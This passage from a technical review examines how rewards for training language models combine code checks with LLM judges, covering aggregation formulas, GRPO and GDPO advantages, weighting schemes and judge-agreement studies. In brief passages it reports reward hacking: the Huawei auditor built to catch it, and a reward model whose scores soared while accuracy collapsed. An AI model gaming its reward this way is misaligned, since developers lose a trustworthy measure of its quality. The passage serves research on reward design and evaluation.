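On a separate set of code tests, the model's accuracy rose from 48.2% to 57.3%. These tests are not fully independent of the judge, because the team kept only cases in which the code's results agreed with labels from the judged rubric. This filtering removes faulty tests, but also tests that could have exposed a mistake by the judge.

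### Code first, then a judge

A system can avoid weighing code against a judge by using the judge only when code can't decide. The Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team (2026), in *SearchArt*, uses this method to train an agent that searches the web for answers to difficult questions. The reward has three parts:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda_1 R_{\text{format}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{turn}}$$

To score the outcome, code first compares the answer with a reference answer, using tests such as an exact match or equal numbers. If they match, the score is 1. Otherwise the result is "inconclusive", and an LLM judge compares the two answers and gives a score from 0 to 1.

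Suppose the question asks for the cause of anthracnose and the reference answer is "Colletotrichum". The code gives a 1 to an answer that matches this exactly. "A fungus of the genus Colletotrichum" may need the judge because it isn't an exact match. A wrong answer, such as "Xanthomonas", also goes to the judge, because the code can't return a 0. Every score below 1 therefore comes from the judge, but a score of 1 can come from either part, so the log has to record which one produced it.

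The judge doesn't receive answers that the code has passed, so the two parts never give conflicting verdicts, but the judge also can't overturn a pass. If the agent guesses "Colletotrichum" without finding any evidence, it still gets full marks for the outcome.

Code also computes the other two terms. The format term is 1 if every call to a search tool is valid and 0 otherwise. The team calls this a hard constraint, but the formula only adds it to the reward, so a run with one malformed call can still receive the outcome reward if it reaches the right answer.

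The turn term depends on how many turns the agent takes, with a limit of 100 in training. It is 1 for runs of 20 to 70 turns and lower outside that range. A run of 15 turns gets 0.5, one of 5 turns gets −0.75, and one of 90 turns gets −0.25. The term is a doubtful measure of good research because an agent that finds solid evidence in five turns still loses reward.

Because the judge decides every failure, its reliability is important. The Huawei team runs a separate auditor that looks for unreliable verdicts and reward hacking, and updates the auditor's instructions as new kinds of hacking appear. Each updated version must catch at least 95% of known hacking cases, wrongly flag fewer than 5% of clean ones, and perform no more than one percentage point worse than the last stable version. RedNote tests new evaluators in a similar way.

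Training raised the agent's score on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, from 61.0 to 70.1. The agent had also learned from new example searches before this stage, so the gain can't be credited to the reward alone.

*SmartSearch* (Wen, Dong and Dou, 2026) instead counts a search query as good only if it passes both a code check and a language model's check. The code counts how many of the retrieved documents the agent has already seen, and fails the query if there are too many. The language model, which is given the correct answer, judges whether the query was necessary and whether the results contained what the agent needed. If the agent searched for "Peach Egg bumps" and then "Peach Egg lumps", the second query might return useful documents and still fail as redundant.

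A query gets a 0 if any part fails it. Each part also outputs a short explanation, so an engineer can see which part failed the query.

The final reward is harder to interpret because it uses only the number of good or bad queries. A correct answer starts at 1 and loses a little for each bad query, down to a floor, while a wrong answer starts at 0 and gains a little for each good query, up to a cap. When Wen and colleagues left these query scores out of the reward in the last training stage, average accuracy fell from 37.5% to 35.1%. They removed the code and language model parts of the scores together, so the comparison doesn't show which helped more.

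### Code that limits a learned score

If the minimum score for correct answers is above the maximum for wrong ones, a wrong answer can never outscore a correct one, however many good queries led to it. HERO, a method from Meta for training on mathematics problems, applies the same idea to a learned score. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) takes that score from an ordinary single-number reward model, but an LLM judge's score would also fit the formula.

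One design combines a code verifier with a reward model because the two have opposite weaknesses. On 750 answers to problems that are hard to check automatically, the best code verifier accepted no wrong answers but recognised only 68% of the correct ones. Code can reject a correct answer for listing the solutions in a different order, for example. With a low passing threshold, the reward model recognised 92% of the correct answers but also accepted 46% of the wrong ones.

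HERO first divides the answers to a problem into those that pass the code verifier and those that fail. Within each set, it rescales the learned scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Tao and colleagues call this stratified normalisation. If s is the rescaled score, the reward is

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha s & \text{if the answer fails} \\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta s & \text{if the answer passes} \end{cases}$$

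The constants α and β set how far the learned score can move the reward. The invented example below uses 0.1 for both, as Tao and colleagues do for problems that are hard to check. The last column shows a plain weighted average with 10% of the weight on code and 90% on the learned score.

| Answer | Code | Learned score | HERO reward | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.73 |
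| B | Pass | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| C | Fail | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| D | Fail | 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 |
| E | Fail | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.18 |

The reward model scores answer C highest, and the plain average puts C well above B, the correct answer. Under HERO, C can't score above 0.1 and B can't score below 0.9. As long as α and β add up to less than 1, any answer that passes the code check scores above any that fails, even when the check is wrong. If C is a correct answer in an unusual format, its high learned score only ranks it first among the answers that failed.

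Rounding the HERO reward to the nearest whole number gives the code's verdict. The difference between the reward and that whole number comes from the learned score, but it only shows how an answer compares with others that received the same verdict. If just one answer passes, it gets 0.9 however good it is, because it is also the lowest-scoring answer among those that passed.

After training on problems that are easy to check, HERO scored 73.2% on a set of hard-to-check problems, compared with 61.0% for training with code alone and 57.2% for training with the reward model alone. Plain weighted averages of the two, with 10%, 50% or 90% of the weight on code, scored between 60.2% and 61.4%, about the same as code alone. In this experiment, adding the learned score helped only when code limited its range.

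The limit has less effect when every answer to a problem gets the same verdict. Suppose the group contained only C, D and E, which all failed the code test. Their rewards differ by at most 0.2, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so their advantages become +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Halving α would not change these advantages. The learned score alone then determines which of the failed answers training reinforces.

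Tao and colleagues want this effect, because code alone would give all three answers an advantage of zero. But it also exposes training to the reward model's mistakes. When they trained with the reward model alone on problems that code couldn't check reliably, the average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Between steps 50 and 100, accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% to below 20%. HERO avoided such a collapse when trained on hard-to-check problems, but it scored only slightly higher on the easy-to-check tests than training with the reward model alone, at 56.8% against 55.1%.

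## Mathematical analysis: what is lost when the scores become one reward

HERO's formula stops a high learned score from overriding a single code check, but RedNote's reward has nine constraints that need this protection. Combining the scores into one number for GRPO can hide a failure, and GRPO then discards more detail when it compares that number with the others in the group.

### How much one score can make up for another

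Compensation occurs when a high score on one dimension makes up for failure on another. For example, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how an answer that misses a critical rubric criterion can recover the lost reward by satisfying easier ones. How much compensation is possible depends on the aggregation formula. The table below applies six formulas to a clarity score c and a grounding score g, with equal weights.

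| Rule | Formula | c = 0.5, g = 0.5 | c = 1, g = 0 | c = 0.9, g = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | (c + g) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Geometric mean | √(c × g) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Product | c × g | 0.25 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Minimum | The lower of c and g | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| All must hold | 1 if both are at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | The mean, but c counts as 0 unless g is at least 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |

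An answer with c = 1 and g = 0 is perfectly clear but entirely ungrounded. The weighted mean gives it the same reward as an answer that is mediocre on both, while every other rule gives it zero.

Statisticians face the same problem when they combine health, income and education into one figure for a country. Da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, describe compensation as an exchange rate: how much one score must rise to offset a small fall in another. Under the equally weighted mean, the rate is always one for one. Under the geometric mean it is c/g, so at c = 0.9 and g = 0.2, offsetting a small loss of grounding takes 4.5 times as much clarity. Under the minimum, no amount of clarity makes up for a fall in the grounding score when grounding is the lower of the two. All three rules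 belong to one family:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{\sum_j w_j x_j^{\,p}}{\sum_j w_j}\right)^{1/p}$$

Setting p to 1 gives the weighted mean. The formula becomes the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. Under the geometric mean, high scores can still compensate for a low one unless the low score is exactly zero.

The product ranks answers in the same order as an unweighted geometric mean, but it penalizes small shortfalls much more. Nine scores of 0.9 have a geometric mean of 0.9 and a product of 0.39.

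### RedNote's gate

Wu and colleagues take a geometric mean of the constraint scores and a weighted mean of the behavioural scores, then multiply the two:

$$B_\delta = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\frac{s_i+\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^{1/m}, \qquad U = \frac{\sum_j w_j s'_j}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad R = B_\delta\, U$$

The s_i are the m constraint scores, and the s'_j are the behavioural scores, with weights w_j. If every constraint score is 1, the gate B is also 1 and the reward equals the behavioural utility U. A lower score on any constraint reduces the whole reward.

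Wu and colleagues smooth the gate with a small constant δ, set to 0.01. They compute the gate through logarithms, so without δ a score of 0 would require the logarithm of 0, which is undefined. The gate would also be extremely sensitive to scores near 0, because the derivative of log B with respect to a score is 1/(m·s_i), which grows without limit as the score approaches 0. Smoothing caps this derivative at 1/(mδ), or about 11 for nine constraints.

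GRPO never differentiates the reward with respect to a score, so this steepness matters mainly because judges are noisy. Suppose an answer has eight perfect constraint scores and a ninth that varies between 0 and 0.01 each time the judge scores it. That variation would move the unsmoothed gate between 0 and 0.60, but the smoothed gate only between 0.60 and 0.65.

But this also means that a complete failure leaves 60% of the reward in place. In the invented log for the succulent question, the bacterial answer had a 0 for Claim Hallucination, 1 on the other eight constraints and 0.9 on every behavioural dimension. Its utility is therefore 0.9 whatever the weights are. If all nine listed constraints enter the gate,

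$$B_\delta = \left(\frac{0.01}{1.01}\right)^{1/9} \approx 0.60, \qquad R \approx 0.60 \times 0.9 \approx 0.54$$

A dull answer that passes every constraint but has a utility of only 0.5 gets a reward of 0.50, which is 0.04 less than the false answer gets. If these two made up the whole group, GRPO would give the false answer an advantage of +1 and the dull one −1, so training would reinforce the false answer about the antibiotic as strongly as if the gap were large.

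The next table compares the published gate with other rules. The last column shows the utility that an answer with no failed constraints would need to tie with the false one.

| Rule | False answer, utility 0.9 | Clean answer, utility 0.5 | Clean utility needed to tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight mean of all 20 scores | 0.895 | 0.725 | 0.81 |
| RedNote's gate with nine constraints | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
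| The same gate with three constraints | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Unsmoothed product | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The gate improves on a plain average because it lowers the answer's score by 0.36 for the false claim, while the average lowers it by only 0.05. Under the average, a clean answer has to be nearly as useful as the flawed one to beat it. The gate also did better than a weighted sum in Wu and colleagues' training runs. Yet they say that failing a constraint makes an answer unusable, and an unusable answer shouldn't beat a usable one.

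The penalty for one failure is mild mostly because of the ninth root, not δ. Without the root, the product of the nine smoothed scores would fall to about 1% of its full value after one failure. The root also means that adding constraints to make the reward stricter reduces the penalty for breaking each existing one. One failure multiplies the reward by 0.21 with three constraints, 0.60 with nine and 0.77 with eighteen.

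When two answers' rewards are close, which one training favors can still depend on δ as well as on the score vectors. Halving δ to 0.005 lowers the false answer's reward to 0.499, just below the clean answer's 0.50, so training now favors the clean answer.

One fault can also make an answer fail several constraints. If the judges had worked correctly, the bacterial answer would have failed LLM Knowledge as well as Claim Hallucination, leaving a factor of 0.36 and a reward of 0.32. A false claim in the first sentence might also fail Highlight Hallucination, which would reduce the factor to 0.21. A broken layout probably fails only Format. Although the gate has no explicit weights, this overlap between dimensions means it can penalise falsehood more than untidiness, as long as several judges detect the falsehood.

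### The cost of hard zeros

An unsmoothed product would give the false answer a reward of 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Huawei, uses such a gate to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that answers questions about images. Its rubrics label each criterion essential or additional. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores, but it drops to 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria get only partial credit. The scores can come from code or an LLM judge. A separate factor sets the reward to 0 for faults such as repetition loops.

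The effect of this gate can be hard to trace because Yu and colleagues first rescale each score within its group. Suppose an answer scores 0.95 on two essential criteria. If every answer in the group has the same two scores, rescaling turns both scores into 1 and the answer keeps its reward. If another answer scores 1 on both, rescaling can turn each 0.95 into 0.5. The first answer then has partial credit on both criteria and loses its entire reward, although its text and raw scores haven't changed.

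More generally, hard zeros erase the differences between failed answers. Under an unsmoothed product, an answer with one false claim gets the same 0 as gibberish, so training does not favor the first over the second. If every answer in a group fails, they all get 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

This can happen very often. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), a pass/fail reward gave credit to only 21 of 6,000 answers. One of the rejected answers had a rubric score of 0.92 out of 1. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that rewards differed within only 6.5% of groups when the policy earned credit solely for a search hit.

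A model can also get stuck on a poor solution when many candidates earn the same reward. Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reward Composition for Conditional GFlowNets*, trained models on simulated drug-design problems in which a minimum requirement gave 82% of possible candidates the same tiny reward. Models that learned only from their own samples could get stuck in this way. Their formula for combining scores averages only the worst fraction of them, which limits how much high scores can make up for low ones without reducing every failure to zero. Averaging the worst tenth of RedNote's 20 scores, which is two scores, would give a reward of 0.45 to the false answer and 0.50 to the clean one.

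However, more variation in the rewards doesn't guarantee an equally large gain in quality. In *RubricSearch* (2026), giving partial credit to a search agent raised the share of groups with differing rewards from 36.5% to 57.7%, but average accuracy rose by only 2.1 percentage points. Strict rewards sometimes train models better. *AdvancedIF* (2025) compared three rewards for following instructions. Rewarding only answers that met every criterion led to a score of 58.1, compared with 53.6 for rewarding the fraction of criteria met and 55.7 for an equal mix of the two. One proposed explanation is that partial credit adds noise, since the verifier can be wrong about any single criterion. The benchmark also required answers to meet every criterion, which favoured the strict reward.

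The harm from a strict gate depends on how often the policy already passes. RedNote's starting model averaged between 0.92 and 0.97 on the three groups of constraints, according to the reward system's own scores. Even if its failures never overlapped, about half of its answers would have no zero among the nine scores. With 16 answers per query, it should be uncommon for every answer in a group to fail, except on queries that are unusually hard for the model. RedNote could probably have used a stricter gate without much harm.

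### What GRPO does to the total

Even with a good formula for combining the scores, GRPO uses only the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows what this loses with an example of two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one answer earns neither reward and the other earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the second answer earns both, the totals are 0 and 2. The gap between the totals doubles, but so does the standard deviation, so the advantages don't change.

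Liu and colleagues, who work mainly at NVIDIA, normalise each reward separately and then add the results:

$$A_k^{(j)} = \frac{r_k^{(j)} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}, \qquad A^{(j)} = \sum_k w_k A_k^{(j)}$$

Here r_k^(j) is answer j's score on reward k, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's scores on that reward. A final step, which the table leaves out, rescales the sums across the whole training batch so that adding more rewards doesn't inflate them. The table's values are 0.71 instead of 1 because Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of answers.

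| Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| Equal | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

GDPO recovers the size of the lead, but it doesn't always separate answers with different strengths. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, where the first reward's scores are 1, 1, 0 and the second's are 0, 0, 1. They write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages, but with equal weights their formula gives zero for all three answers. The second reward is always 1 minus the first, so the normalised scores are opposites and cancel.

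A similar problem occurs in the succulent example, where averaging gave answer B (true, broken layout) and answer C (false, good layout) the same score. Normalising each dimension separately gives B +1 for grounding and −1 for format, and gives C the reverse. These values cancel, and both answers have average clarity, so both still get an advantage of zero.

Clarity scores in that group ranged only from 0.7 to 0.9, but normalisation spreads them from −1.41 to +1.41, a wider range than grounding's. Normalising each reward separately stops one with a large scale from dominating the total. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives this as one reason to use GDPO. However, it also means that a trivial difference can count as much as a serious one. If a judge's clarity scores vary mostly by chance, GDPO amplifies that random variation.

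Liu and colleagues tested the method on tool calls, mathematics and code. The table shows some of their results. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition. The length limit was 4,000 tokens.

| Model and measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tool-call accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
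| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME answers over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME answers over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

The tool-call results are averages over five runs. On AIME, neither method made these models more accurate than before training. Both made answers much shorter, but accuracy fell less with GDPO. On an easier set of mathematics problems, however, the 7B model scored slightly higher with GRPO (94.1%) than with GDPO (93.9%). A coding model trained on three rewards passed about as many tests with either method, but its programs had fewer bugs with GDPO.

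Dr. GRPO's simpler remedy is to skip the division. With this change, tool-call accuracy was 29.3%, close to GRPO's, but none of the outputs had the correct format.

Code computed every reward in these experiments, so they don't show how a judge's errors affect GDPO. In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) at Apple applied GDPO to image captions, with judges scoring accuracy, coverage and language, and report better results than with GRPO. They also prove that GRPO loses information when scores are continuous, because if the other answers in a group stay the same, it gives an answer the same advantage for every score vector with the same total.

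Under either method, training still uses one advantage per answer. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) makes a similar point about rubric rewards under GRPO, where the detail is in the measurement and not in the optimiser. GDPO makes the advantage harder to trace, because each dimension's mean and standard deviation within the group must be logged as well as the figures for the batch. It also sums the normalised scores, so applying it directly to RedNote's 20 dimensions would remove the gate and again let high scores on some dimensions offset low scores on others.

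### Paying for one quality only when another is present

Liu and colleagues' experiments also show that lowering a reward's weight may not be enough to protect an important quality. Models learned to keep their answers short within about 100 training steps, and their accuracy fell at first. With the weight for correctness fixed at 1, reducing the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many AIME answers exceeded the length limit. That number clearly rose only when the weight was reduced to 0.25. When one reward is much easier to obtain than another, training may still favor it even at a low weight.

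They therefore tried a threshold-conditioned reward, which pays for an easy quality k only if a harder one, l, reaches a threshold t:

$$\tilde r_k = r_k \times \mathbf{1}[r_l \ge t]$$

The last factor is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't.

The mathematics experiment was changed so that an answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. Before the change, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both had a total reward of 1. Afterwards, the short wrong answer had 0. The 7B model's AIME accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO, which raised it above its score before training. More answers broke the length limit (29.2% with GRPO and 12.3% with GDPO) because short wrong answers no longer earned a reward. Changing the weight of the length reward also had a more predictable effect once that reward depended on correctness.

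The same rule separates the two tied succulent answers. If clarity and format count only when grounding is 1, B, the true answer, keeps its reward of 0.6, while the reward for C, the tidy false one, falls to 0. GRPO then gives B an advantage of +0.58 and C one of −0.96, so training favours B. If clarity depended on format instead, C would keep its 0.6 and B would lose its credit for clarity.

Code can also decide whether a judge's score counts toward the reward. Ye and colleagues give the language reward only if the ratio of the caption's length to a reference caption's length falls between two limits. A caption with excellent prose can therefore get a language reward of 0. An engineer reading the log needs both the judge's original score and the score after the length check, because a 0 could mean either bad writing or the wrong length.

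### Where the weights come from

A weight sets how much a quality counts, but interpreting it requires knowing who or what chose it. At RedNote, experts set the behavioural weights, so an engineer who traces a reward to those weights can ask them why, for example, usefulness counts for more than variety. The formula doesn't contain the reason, and the experts' numbers may not produce the priorities they intended.

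Fitted weights, like those in OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards, come from a stated ranking of example answers, and another team with the same data can reproduce them. These weights are harder to interpret as priorities. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues point out that weights estimated from life-satisfaction surveys reflect statistical association, not how much something ought to matter. In a reward model, grounding might get a small weight only because few of the example pairs differed in grounding.

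ENCORE derives weights from the scores themselves. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, had a language model rate the answers in about 70,000 pairs on ten safety rules. They then calculated each rule's entropy, H, which is high when ratings spread evenly over the scale and low when they cluster on a few values. Rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the answer that people preferred, with a correlation of −0.93 between entropy and accuracy. ENCORE therefore gives them less weight:

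$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

The constant τ, set to 2, controls how strongly entropy affects the weights. On the safety tasks in RewardBench, a test of reward models, the model picked the better answer 88.5% of the time with these weights, 85.5% with equal weights, and 86.0% with weights chosen by a small trained network.

Li and colleagues call the weights highly interpretable. Anyone with the ratings can recompute them, but they depend on how a judge distributes its scores, not on how important a rule is. Low entropy also doesn't always mean that a judge is reliable. A judge that passes every answer doesn't distinguish between answers at all, yet its entropy is 0. It would get 49% of the weight alongside a yes-or-no rule that passes half of the answers and a ten-point rule with evenly spread ratings.

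Li and colleagues justify the penalty by proving that fitting gives almost no weight to a rule that doesn't rate better answers above worse ones. The proof is about uninformative rules, which include a judge that passes everything. The maximum entropy also depends on the length of the scale. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 for a yes-or-no score and 2.30 for a ten-point score. When a reward combines code with judges, ENCORE could favour the code merely because its tests have two outcomes.

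Whatever their source, the stated weights may differ from the effective ones. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu et al., 2026) defines a criterion's gain as the average score a judge gives to answers that satisfy the criterion minus the average it gives to answers that don't. In a weighted sum, the criterion's effective weight is its stated weight multiplied by this gain. Suppose a grounding judge gives true answers 0.7 and false ones 0.5 on average, while a format check gives 1 to answers that pass and 0 to those that fail. The gains are 0.2 and 1, so with equal stated weights, format counts five times as much as grounding.

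Fan and colleagues found that rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same gain made the rankings worse, even when they had the correct labels. With one judge, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because stretching a cautious judge's scores also stretches its errors. They had more success limiting how far any one criterion can separate two answers. That limit depends on the scores in the current group, so a criterion's influence on the reward can change from one prompt to the next.

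## Rating studies: agreement with experts and overlap between dimensions

Formulas for combining scores take the judges' verdicts as given, so they can't make up for a false claim that the judges miss. Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its scores with people's ratings of the same answers. Such studies can also test whether scores with different names measure different qualities. If they don't, a vector of 20 scores may contain only a few separate pieces of information.

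### How RedNote tested its judges

Wu and colleagues report results for 17 of the 20 dimensions. Each dimension had its own test set of 800 to 3,600 examples, which RedNote labelled in-house and kept separate from the data it used to calibrate the judges. The sets include answers with known faults, such as hallucinations.

For nine dimensions the measure is accuracy, the share of examples on which the judge's verdict matches the expert's yes-or-no label. For the other eight, experts chose the better of two answers, and the measure is AUC, short for "area under the curve". With N pairs, where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l the other one and s the judge's score,

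$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s(y_w^{(i)}) > s(y_l^{(i)})] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s(y_w^{(i)}) = s(y_l^{(i)})]\Big)$$

This is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Random scores would give about 50%. The size of the gap between the two scores doesn't matter, so 0.51 against 0.50 counts as much as 0.9 against 0.1.

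The table compares RedNote's judges with two baselines. GenRM is a language model trained to write out its reasoning and then give scores. The rubric baseline writes a new rubric for each query, which it learned to do from a small set of expert-written rubrics.

| Dimension | Measure | GenRM | Rubric | RedNote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight Hallucination | Accuracy | 49.3% | 69.1% | 92.9% |
| Claim Hallucination | Accuracy | 52.9% | 66.8% | 91.9% |
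| LLM Knowledge | Accuracy | 84.2% | 84.2% | 85.8% |
| Self Consistency | Accuracy | 59.7% | 64.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer Quality | Accuracy | 64.0% | 65.7% | 82.4% |
| Multi-round Repeat Conflict | Accuracy | 80.6% | 83.4% | 94.2% |
| Query Satisfaction | Accuracy | 71.5% | 73.3% | 87.2% |
| Planning Quality | AUC | 84.7% | 73.7% | 89.5% |
| Reference Satisfaction | AUC | 76.0% | 82.3% | 84.4% |
| Answer Firstness | AUC | 80.5% | 95.1% | 97.7% |
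| Redundant Repetition | AUC | 78.0% | 85.9% | 98.4% |
| Overall preference | AUC | 70.9% | 72.1% | 86.5% |

RedNote's judges scored between 90.8% and 97.9% on the six dimensions that the table leaves out. They beat both baselines by a wide margin on hallucination, which is probably the most important result for a search engine. The weakest result is for self-consistency, where more than one verdict in five was wrong, even though spotting a contradiction requires only the answer itself.

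LLM Knowledge is the dimension that ought to catch a false claim copied from a user's note, but RedNote's judge may be less than two points more accurate on it than a rule that passes every answer. Both baselines have exactly the same accuracy, 84.19%, which would happen if both passed every answer and 84.19% of the test answers deserved a pass.

LLM judges can match human ratings less often than a rule that ignores the answer. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three recent LLM judges on nine sets of human ratings. In one set, which rates chatbot replies, a constant prediction matched the human label 60.0% of the time, while the three LLM judges matched it between 39.2% and 54.6% of the time.

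Errors also add up across dimensions. RedNote's gate multiplies the constraint scores, and the table shows accuracy for six of them. If the judges' errors were independent and live answers were as hard to judge as the test examples, all six verdicts would be right for only 44% of answers. Even if the errors overlapped as much as possible, the figure couldn't exceed 78%, the accuracy for self-consistency, which is the lowest of the six. Live answers are probably easier to judge, because the test sets concentrate on faults. But each wrong 0 reduces an otherwise clean answer's reward by about 40%.

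Wu and colleagues give no results for Format, Response Length or No Supply Reject. Code checks the first two, so expert ratings are less necessary there, although experts might still disagree with the length limits. The missing results matter more for No Supply Reject, because an LLM judges whether the model was right to decline.

### Why the overall score agrees less with experts

For the last row of the table, experts picked the better answer overall in 2,800 pairs, with answers drawn from earlier versions of the model and from human writers. Seven of the eight dimensions tested with AUC scored above the overall score's 86.5%, and the eighth, Reference Satisfaction, scored slightly below it.

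Part of the reason may be that narrow questions are easier. Two experts can easily agree on which answer gives its main point sooner, but they may disagree on whether an answer that gets to the point quickly with little evidence is better than a thorough one that rambles. The pairs may also differ in difficulty. If RedNote chose pairs with a clear difference on the dimension being tested, an AUC of 98% would be easier to reach than on pairs with mixed strengths.

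The aggregation could also be at fault. The judges might score every dimension correctly while the gate and weights trade them off differently from the experts, or the experts might care about something that no dimension covers, such as safety. RedNote could separate these explanations by publishing how often two experts agree on the overall choice and how well other formulas do with the same scores. Wu and colleagues credit the result to their two-layer design but don't compare it with a plain average of the same 20 scores.

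Because the answers mix human and model writing, RedNote's overall score might also benefit from distinguishing the two. One of Rao and Callison-Burch's sets contains answers by ChatGPT and by Reddit users. A baseline that used only the source of each answer matched the human label 68.1% of the time, and none of the judges did significantly better or worse.

### What agreement with people can establish

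An agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. Rao and Callison-Burch measured how often a single human rater matched the average of the others. On learner essays this happened 51.4% of the time, and the three LLM judges scored well below that, at 14.1% to 29.8%. On the ChatGPT and Reddit answers the same judges scored 65.0% to 71.6%, above the human figure of 55.4%. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which grades judges for retrieval-based answers, counts a judge as human-like if its agreement with people lies within one standard deviation of the human average. RedNote's figures come without a measure of human agreement to compare them with.

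The labels may not measure what their names suggest. Researchers test a new measure's convergent validity by comparing it with an accepted one. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this comparison proves little if the accepted measure is doubtful. It examines three papers that used SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, to validate LLM judges of fluency. Only one gave its judge the definition that the human annotators had used, and the rating scales ranged from three points to a hundred.

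RedNote avoids this mismatch by having its experts calibrate and test the judges against a common standard, so the test shows whether the judges learned RedNote's standard, not whether the standard is right. Its senior experts also settle each disagreement, which leaves one label per example. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out that many rating criteria allow more than one valid interpretation. A judge may then be marked wrong for an interpretation that a reasonable expert would share. This is a bigger concern when rating usefulness than when checking a fact such as the cause of anthracnose.

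Judges can also reach high agreement without measuring the quality they are meant to rate. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), scorers that ignored that quality still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. This is one reason to test judges by editing answers as well as by measuring agreement.

### Judges that have to read documents and earlier turns

Independent tests of judges that read retrieved documents give much lower figures than RedNote's. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs of answers, each with its source documents. Judges were told to compare the answers in a fixed order of priority: whether refusing was right, then faithfulness to the documents, then completeness, then conciseness. The two answers in each pair differ mainly on one of these criteria.

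The researchers showed each judge every pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, and counted the judge as correct only if it chose the better answer both times. Random guessing would score 25%. The best of the 20 models, OpenAI's o1, averaged 55.3%. DeepSeek-R1, which RedNote uses for its judges, averaged 51.9%. The table shows results for question answering.

| What separates the two answers | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
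|---|---|---|
| One wrongly refuses although the documents contain the answer | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| One rightly refuses because the documents don't contain the answer | 52.0% | 48.4% |
| One is more faithful to the documents | 72.0% | 84.4% |
| One is more complete | 41.2% | 48.4% |
| One is more concise | 20.4% | 15.3% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may well do better, but the figures for DeepSeek-R1 are still relevant to RedNote's design. DeepSeek-R1 recognised a correct refusal only about half the time, and correct refusal is the only judged dimension for which Wu and colleagues give no result.

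Both models did worse than guessing on conciseness. The concise answers in these pairs averaged 116 tokens and the others 281, so a judge that favours longer answers will reliably choose the wrong one. Yet RedNote reports AUCs of 98.4% for Redundant Repetition and 96.1% for Answer Useful, which covers conciseness. Each RedNote judge answers a narrower question, which may explain part of the difference. Xu and colleagues found that naming the relevant criterion helped most with conciseness and correct refusals, but the average gain was small. Calibration or easier pairs probably account for much of the rest.

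ContextualJudgeBench's strict scoring also lowers the figures. *RAG-RewardBench* (2024) tested 45 reward models on 1,485 pairs of retrieval-based answers. The strongest, Skywork-Critic 70B, chose the better answer 78.3% of the time, but it averaged only 39.6% on ContextualJudgeBench. RedNote's judges score each answer alone, so the order of the answers can't affect which one they prefer, and their chance level would be 50% instead of 25%.

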